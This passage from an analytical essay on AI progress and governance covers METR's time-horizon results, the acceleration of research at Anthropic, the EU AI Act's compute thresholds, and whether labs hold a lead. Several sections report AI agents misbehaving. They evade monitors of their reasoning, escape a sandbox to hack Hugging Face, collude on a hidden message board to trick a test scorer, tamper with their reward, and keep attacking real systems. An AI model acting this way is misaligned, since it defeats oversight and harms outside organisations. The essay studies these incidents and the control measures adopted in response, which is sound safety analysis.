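METR therefore added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling every 3.6 months.

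METR also tested models on work that is hard to mark automatically. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These failures matter for plans that rely on AI to do safety research. Designing good tests is a large part of that research, while a computer can score much of the work of making AI more capable. AI could therefore speed up capability research first. People also need to check the AI's safety work, and checking it may be getting harder. OpenAI found that in some tests the later GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, as the blogger thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

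Progress can also be smooth on one measure and surprising on another. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Forecasters using data up to April 2026 expected time horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably already 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate is rough because Astra solves nearly all the tasks, but it seems years ahead of the forecast.

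### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. A larger role in research does not necessarily mean faster progress. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

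The private version of that report was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

METR staff then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes them as saying they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

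Part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI created to combine many tests into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If the causes simply add together, the scores would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

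Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that details of what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a real risk, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

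The evidence METR could publish has several weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the scores give speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4 times. Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals. METR also warned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which would make later growth look more impressive.

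The philosopher Toby Ord argues that one model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and that such a jump in size tends to bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4 after allowing for this. His argument is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, since compute can increase in one large step and still grow at its usual average rate. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

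Industry-wide figures are less dramatic. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, as Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

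Anthropic went further on 10 November than it had in August, telling investors that AI had met the company's threshold for doubling the pace of progress, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The company based this on what it expected from future models and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

### Messier work inside AI companies

If half of a researcher's work is coding, and AI makes coding instant but nothing else faster, the researcher can at most double their output. Commenters on an essay by Thomas Kwa make this point, and one adds that testing more ideas doesn't by itself produce better ones. This may help explain why a company can speed up much less than its employees report. Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this estimate very weak evidence.

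OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) complete ordinary research tasks. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs monitoring training runs, but at only 25 per cent of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models.

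Naam uses these figures to argue that METR's charts and *AI 2027* greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark extrapolations give task lengths 33 and 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* forecast was off by a factor of more than 100.

The gap is too large to ignore, but error explains only part of it. METR times skilled people who may be new to a task, and an expert in that exact job can be up to ten times faster. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, which makes the trend harder to interpret. An 80 per cent success rate is also a demanding standard. At a success rate of about 50 per cent, OpenAI's agents handle tasks of two to four hours, still far below a working week.

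### How *AI 2027* has fared

In early 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues graded their scenario's predictions for 2025. They found the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By November, Rodriguez and thezvi thought the world was several months ahead of the scenario, because METR had found a speed-up in AI research that the scenario does not reach until early 2027.

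That comparison requires a conversion, because *AI 2027* counts progress in algorithms and METR measured progress in capabilities. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power each contributed half of the old rate of progress. If computing power keeps growing as before, doubling the total rate requires algorithms to improve three times as fast, roughly the scenario's figure for January 2027. With METR's low estimate of 1.3, algorithms need to improve only 1.6 times as fast, which is much closer to the figure for early 2026. So events may be ahead of the scenario or roughly on schedule, but by Naam's measure of task length they are far behind it.

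### Which shapes the record makes less likely

AI has passed through years of intermediate abilities at several large companies with enormous numbers of chips, which is evidence against the idea that a small, obscure project would leap from weak AI to something far beyond human ability. The leap Yudkowsky described could still come later, once AI can do all of its own research, but no existing system can do that. Specialists at OpenAI attribute most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra to people.

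Slow progress in AI's abilities also looks less likely. Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim has held up better because it is about how slowly people put those abilities to use. The failures on judgement tasks and on much of OpenAI's own work are what we would expect if real work is harder to automate than tests suggest.

The assumption that outsiders will see takeoff coming is weaker. METR's estimate relied partly on three internal models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

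We don't yet have the evidence to distinguish fast, continuous growth from the start of a software explosion, because both could double the pace of progress. If AI is only a better research tool, the pace may then settle at its new level, whereas in an explosion the next doubling of ability comes sooner than the last, even without more chips. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

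Nobody has run the experiment with a fixed number of chips, either. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. Some of the gain from AI research may therefore come from spending more on computing, and that part would slow if companies ran short of computing power.

In Yudkowsky's reactor example, Fermi's team knew roughly when the reaction would sustain itself because they tracked the neutrons as they added each layer. The equivalent measure for AI is how much further research each improvement makes possible, with computing power held constant. AI companies hold most of the data needed to estimate this.

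## Assuming what kind of AI is dangerous, and where

Planners can be right about the speed of takeoff and still expect the wrong kind of AI, or look for danger at the wrong stage of its development. Researchers, legislators and companies have all made such assumptions, and enough has happened since to check several of them.

### Agents that maximise a goal

Early work on AI safety often pictured an agent with a fixed goal. In the usual formal version, the agent has a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome *o* a score, and it chooses the action *a* with the highest expected score:

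expected score of *a* = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

*P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*. Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that nearly any such agent would try to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both help with nearly any goal.

Some researchers therefore looked for a utility function that would make an agent accept correction. "Corrigibility" (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) shows why this is hard. An agent that scores more for finishing its task than for being off has a reason to disable the off switch, while one that scores more for being off has a reason to press the switch itself. None of the solutions in the paper met all the conditions it set.

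The first widely useful general AI systems were different. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next piece of a text, and it would continue either a recipe or a villain's speech. The essay "Simulators" (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, argued that such a model is better understood as something that can imitate many characters than as an agent with its own goal.

Critics concluded that the theory had failed to anticipate language models. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4's grasp of ordinary moral judgements was evidence that telling an AI what people value was easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had suggested. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting it to act on them. By that account, language models had not addressed the main problem.

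Others think the theory was early. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi writes, "It is not an agent? We can and will make it an agent." Companies had strong commercial reasons to turn language models into agents, and from 2024 they relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

The behaviour of OpenAI's models in mid-2026 supports this view and is close to what Omohundro predicted. During tests of their hacking ability, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to a larger group of agents, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

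Anthropic has experimental evidence that rewards can produce such behaviour. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around monitoring. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

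Still, these agents differ somewhat from those in the early theory. OpenAI's agents took on goals from one another, and some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The behaviour of a machine maximising one fixed goal should not change so much with its instructions.

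The early warnings about resources and resistance therefore apply better to today's models than the mathematics does. OpenAI now rewards its models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. This is a modest version of what "Corrigibility" called for, but OpenAI does it by grading behaviour rather than writing a utility function. The theory also gave no reason to expect that agents would write out much of their reasoning in English, where a monitor can read it.

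### Classing AI by its use

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorted systems by their intended use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A company selling a recruitment system would have had to check its data, keep records and arrange for human oversight. Most other systems would have faced few duties or none.

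This depended on each system having an intended purpose. But the same general-purpose model can screen job applications, tutor a child and write malicious software. If an employer built a recruitment tool on such a model, most of the duties would fall on people who could neither inspect nor change the model. A danger from the model itself, such as help with making a weapon, might not come under any listed use.

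Officials noticed the gap before most of the public did. A compromise text from November 2021 mentioned general-purpose systems, mainly to clarify that the high-risk rules did not automatically apply to their makers. ChatGPT appeared a year later, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for obligations on what it called foundation models. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead, partly because they feared holding back European developers. Negotiators reached an agreement in December.

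The 2024 law has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Their developers must document them, publish a summary of the training material and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Most of the original design survived. An unfair recruitment system harms applicants in much the same way whatever model it uses, so the duties attached to that use remained useful. But the design had no way to impose duties on the model's developer. Legislators could add one because, partly by luck, they had not finished the bill. If they had passed it in early 2022, they would have had to amend the law.

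### Counting the computation used in training

The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would need almost 800 years to do that many, but 10,000 such chips could do it in about a month.

For most language models, a good approximation is

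training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) that the model uses for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in its training. Applied to the figures that three developers published, it gives:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
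| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |

As training methods improve, developers can train increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed computation threshold. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of the computation of Llama 3.1 but did better on many tests. "Algorithmic progress in language models" (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At eight months per halving, matching the performance of a model that needed 10^25 operations would take an eighth as many two years later.

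"Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance" (Toby Ord, 2025) describes another weakness of training-compute thresholds. A model can often give better answers if it does more computation when someone uses it, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 200 billion operations to produce one, so a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 operations and a million tokens of reasoning take 2,000 times as many. The threshold doesn't count this computation, so a model below it may become more capable than the threshold implies if its user can pay.

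Training computation does not always rise from one model to the next. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. OpenAI had found that it could gain more by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more.

The best defence of the threshold is that it only needs to be a first filter. Heim and Koessler argue in "Training Compute Thresholds" (2024) that regulators can use training computation to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but should not use it alone to decide what safeguards those models need. Developers can estimate that computation before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. The threshold also spares most small developers, who can't afford anything near 10^25 operations.

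The law partly follows this advice. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, a developer can argue that a model above it poses no such risk, and the Commission can move the threshold. If officials use these powers, the law does not depend on the assumption that computation tracks danger. It does depend on that assumption if they lack the staff to examine models below the threshold. The threshold probably still covers the most advanced models, since companies continue to use enormous amounts of computation on them. It is less useful for later models that need less computation.

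The obvious alternative is to measure ability directly, as OpenAI's own rules try to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets legal requirements, notes that its internal rules do not depend on computation thresholds. But ability is also hard to reduce to one number. In late 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

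perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th of *n* tokens before seeing it. A model that always gave the right token a 1 in 10 chance would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity therefore shares the weakness Ord found in counting training operations. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, which would help.

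### Safeguards that started at release

Many company safeguards became strict only when a model was about to reach the public. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, but required them during development only for models with "Critical" capability. This made sense against misuse, because criminals outside a company can't misuse a model without access to it.

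Frontier AI safety policies have always covered more than the release of models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists commitments to test models during training and to halt development if safeguards fall behind. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the 2025 version for covering misaligned models that a company uses internally, but found the proposed safeguards against them inadequate.

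In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule triggered by release would never have applied to it. Agents had first communicated without permission and reached the internet in May, during training. One team noticed some of this that month, but the leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was.

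METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July, so the investigation left out the earlier behaviour in training.

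The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left them connected. One model continued after recognising that its target was real. Another suspected that its target was real but convinced itself otherwise, and the newest stopped once it realised. Anthropic considers these cases closer to operational failures than alignment failures, though its August post also blamed the models' recklessness and motivated reasoning.

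The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

The safeguards for released models would probably have helped a great deal. Anthropic says its safeguards would have blocked what its models did. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. These are the companies' own judgements, and OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. METR and Redwood did not assess the safeguards. Even so, the evidence suggests that the fault was in the rules about when to switch the safeguards on, rather than in the safeguards themselves.

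The companies had a reason to switch off some of the safeguards. A filter that blocks hacking would make a dangerous model look harmless in a test of hacking. But that reason doesn't apply to a monitor that alerts a person when a model leaves the test environment, because the monitor need not affect what the model can do inside it.

The danger was also foreseeable. OpenAI already monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it later wrote that this effort had missed evaluations. Extending the monitoring takes substantial computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the models being monitored. But both companies ended up pausing some of their work anyway.

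### The rules after July

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would monitor all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

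Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Testers must check that the environment is sealed, confirm that each task can be solved, and watch the model in real time. Impossible tasks had mattered at OpenAI, where 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board had never been solved by any of its models. Anthropic also wants models to be given instructions such as "do not access the internet" instead of being told that they have no internet access, because if that claim is false, a model may treat it as evidence that real systems are part of the test.

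In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines covered neither internal nor external deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They would have addressed what happened in May, but not every other stage at which a model might cause harm.

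The new controls had already failed once by then. On 20 September a research model in training gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A month later OpenAI said it would end internet access for frontier models during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also concludes that developers should not rely on isolation alone to contain very capable models.

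Rules that cover every stage are more likely to help with an unfamiliar incident than rules for hacking tests. Some of the other changes are modelled closely on the last incident. Anthropic admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us" of such severe misalignment, and added a test with a faulty environment and no permitted solution. The test is useful, but a model could pass it and still misbehave in other ways. OpenAI expects that future incidents may not resemble this one.

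### A loss of influence without a takeover

Monitors and sealed environments guard against an AI doing something people have forbidden. They would be little use if people handed control to AI one permitted step at a time.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of this work more cheaply, those institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if no AI seizes power or wants it.

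The paper compares this to countries whose governments get most of their money from oil. Such governments depend less on taxing their citizens and often listen to them less. AI could have the same effect on a government that draws most of its revenue from a few highly automated companies. People might try to use the state to protect their wages, but those companies could spend their profits on lobbying it, and by then AI systems might produce most of the news voters read. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become irreversible and eventually threaten human survival.

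If they are right, much of the preparation for a sudden takeover would be of little use. Keeping individual AI systems obedient would help, but a perfectly obedient system can still replace a worker or help a company lobby. Governments would also need to track measures such as the share of income that goes to human labour, and to choose which decisions to reserve for people.

A common reply is that people with obedient AI would see this coming. They could ask it where their interests were at risk, and have it negotiate, campaign or invest for them. They would still own property and have votes, so they would not lose control just by losing their jobs. A slow change would also leave time for laws and elections to correct it, which a sudden takeover might not.

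This reply is strongest for people who own a good deal and live under a government that has to listen to them. It is weaker for people who depend on wages, or whose rulers could use obedient AI to replace police and soldiers who might refuse orders. Competition is another problem. thezvi argues that even if companies solved alignment, people would keep giving AI more authority because each step would bring some local benefit. A company that kept people in charge might lose business to one that didn't, even if it understood the danger.

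The argument that AI would cause an irreversible loss is therefore weaker than the argument that it would shift bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues have to assume that people's remaining votes and property won't protect them, while their critics have to assume that people will use both in time to prevent the loss.

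## Assuming who leads in AI

Many people who plan for advanced AI assign a task to one company or country because they expect it to be ahead. For example, Magma, the hypothetical AI company in Karnofsky's scenario, could safely delay for a long time only because no careless rival was close behind. If a rival were four weeks behind, the delay might change only which company released a dangerous system.

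### What planners ask of a leader

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values and was about to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

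To keep this promise, OpenAI would have to identify one such project. If three companies all expect to succeed within two years, there is no obvious one to assist, and each can wait for the others to stop. OpenAI later cited the promise as one way it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. But Euronews (2026) reported that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 left it out. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, wrote that the solution was to share AGI so broadly that nobody held all the power.

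Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the February 2026 version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's reason is that with so much competition, stopping whenever continuing would be dangerous might not make the world safer.

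That is a fair point about a company acting alone, since its pause could put a less careful developer in front. But if every developer will pause only when it has a clear lead, and none has one, nobody pauses, even if all of them would prefer to stop together.

In "Situational Awareness" (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take charge of a national project to build AI far beyond human ability, which he compared to the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. He argued that a comfortable lead over China would let the Americans use some of that lead to work on safety. The lead is smaller in *AI 2027*, where a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, is only a few months behind the American OpenBrain. This makes it hard for OpenBrain and the US government to slow down when they find signs that their AI is dangerous.

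In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one country seems about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project by hacking it or, if necessary, attacking its data centres. Fear of sabotage should then deter every country from seeking such power.

These plans make different assumptions about who leads. A pause by one company works only if that company is months ahead. A government project needs its country to be ahead, but it can absorb several companies. Deterrence fails if a country can gain a large lead before its rivals notice. Laws depend less on who is ahead, because legislators can write rules for every developer that might be.

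### Who has been at the top

Epoch AI counts 17 models that took first place on its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks. GPT-4, which led before them, held first place for 352 days, and no model since has held it for 100 days.

But a company often replaces its own model. In the September 2026 scores from Epoch AI, first place passed from one developer to another only nine times:

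| Developer in first place | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | |

Anyone who had to test each new leading model before other people relied on it would have had to start again 17 times in a little over two years. A government that kept inspectors inside whichever company was leading would have had to move them nine times. It would not have had to move them at all if it had put inspectors in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from the start.

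The table also makes the lead look less stable than it was. OpenAI was in first place for 668 of the 831 days between February 2024 and June 2026, or 80 per cent. Google's two periods in first place lasted less than six weeks in total.

Some changes of leader are too small to trust. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top estimated score as a change of leader, even if it is well within the margin of error. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had led for a long time, by about 0.3 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is 0.3 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in an earlier edition of the scores but 0.8 points ahead in the September edition. The number of changes is therefore eight or nine, depending on the edition.

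### How far ahead the leader has been

A company can stay in first place for months with a rival just behind it if it releases a better model each time the rival catches up. For a pause, the important figure is how long other companies take to match a given model.

In the September scores, ten OpenAI models took first place between September 2024 and April 2026. Another developer matched each of them six weeks to seven months later, with a median of about three and a half months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook four of the models at once, so the ten cases are not independent.

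Small differences in score also greatly affect this estimate. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, came within 0.2 points of OpenAI's o3 after 12 weeks, but no rival passed o3 for seven months. OpenAI's lead was therefore nearly three months if a near tie counts as catching up, or seven months if a rival had to pass o3.

A company may also be unable to tell whether it has a short lead. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 Pro has a 90 per cent confidence interval from about 159 to 165 points. The index has been rising by 14 points a year, so those 6 points equal about five months of progress. Comparisons between two models may be more reliable than this suggests, because some errors probably affect both scores in the same way. Still, a one-month lead is only about 1.2 points.

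Anthropic's condition for pausing would rarely have applied on these figures. The company led for 124 of the 831 days, and when it regained first place in June 2026, its 0.8-point lead represented about three weeks of progress.

#### Models that nobody outside has tested

Epoch AI's index ranks models that outsiders can test, and companies may have better ones that outsiders can't. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model. Its tables list Google's AI co-mathematician and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without scores.

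Companies also choose when to release a model. Epoch AI dates the announcement of o3 to December 2024 and its release to April 2025. Google was in first place for the last couple of weeks before the release. If the o3 that OpenAI announced was already as good as the one it released, Google was not ahead in those weeks, and the number of times the lead passed from one developer to another falls from nine to seven.

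A company deciding whether to pause knows about its own unreleased models but has to guess about everyone else's. If it compares its best internal model with what its rivals have released, it will tend to overestimate its lead. Several companies could make this mistake at once, each believing it was ahead. A company that doesn't want to pause has an incentive to understate its lead, and can point to what its rivals might be hiding. Outsiders would find it hard to check either claim.

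### The American lead and the models behind it

The assumption about countries has been more accurate. Every model that has ranked first came from an American company, although one of the three developers, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. That might make DeepMind harder for a US government project to absorb than the other two.

Epoch AI estimated that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were an average of 7 months behind American ones, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. For each day, it measured the time since the best American model last scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal.

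Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3. The best American model had passed that score on 5 March, so by the same method Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind.

DeepSeek, another Chinese company, had already shown how short a lead might be. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 does. On Epoch's scores, R1 was the first model from any of OpenAI's rivals, American or foreign, to beat o1-mini, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier. R1 was still about 3 points below the full o1, but according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

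R1 was also an *open-weight* model, meaning that DeepSeek published its parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. A government can't recall a model once people have copied it, and a pause by an American company doesn't stop them from using it or training it further. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so how quickly open models catch up matters for both competition between countries and misuse by individuals.

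Estimates of the lag depend on what researchers measure. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
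|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, through most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, recent models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

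The figures do not show a clear trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking was shrinking, but Epoch's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. The average lag in general ability rose by a month, but the choice of models and dates could easily explain that.

Open models seem to be further behind on hard practical tasks than on general tests. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on offensive hacking, including tasks built on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web page code. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model on these tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Its developers may have trained it partly on stronger models' answers, which might help more with ordinary questions than with long, difficult attacks. They may also have aimed for high scores on public tests.

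The hacking estimates are therefore the better guide for a planner worried about hacking. They suggest that a dangerous ability will reach a model anyone can download perhaps six months after it appears in a closed one. That is longer than the general figure, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. When open models catch up, people may get the ability without the leading companies' protections.

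### A three-month pause

Suppose the leading company stops improving its AI for three months to work on safety. Its lead after the pause is

remaining lead = *L* − *s* × *p*

where *L* is its lead at the start, *p* is the length of the pause in months, and *s* is the pace of its rivals compared with normal. If rivals carry on at their normal pace, *s* is 1.

| | Six-month lead | One-month lead | No clear leader |
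|---|---|---|---|
| Time before anyone has better AI than at the start | 3 months | 1 month | None |
| The company's position after the pause | 3 months ahead | 2 months behind | 3 months behind |

The plan works if the company has a six-month lead. It can study the most capable AI in the world for three months and still be ahead when it starts again. It could then decide again whether to continue.

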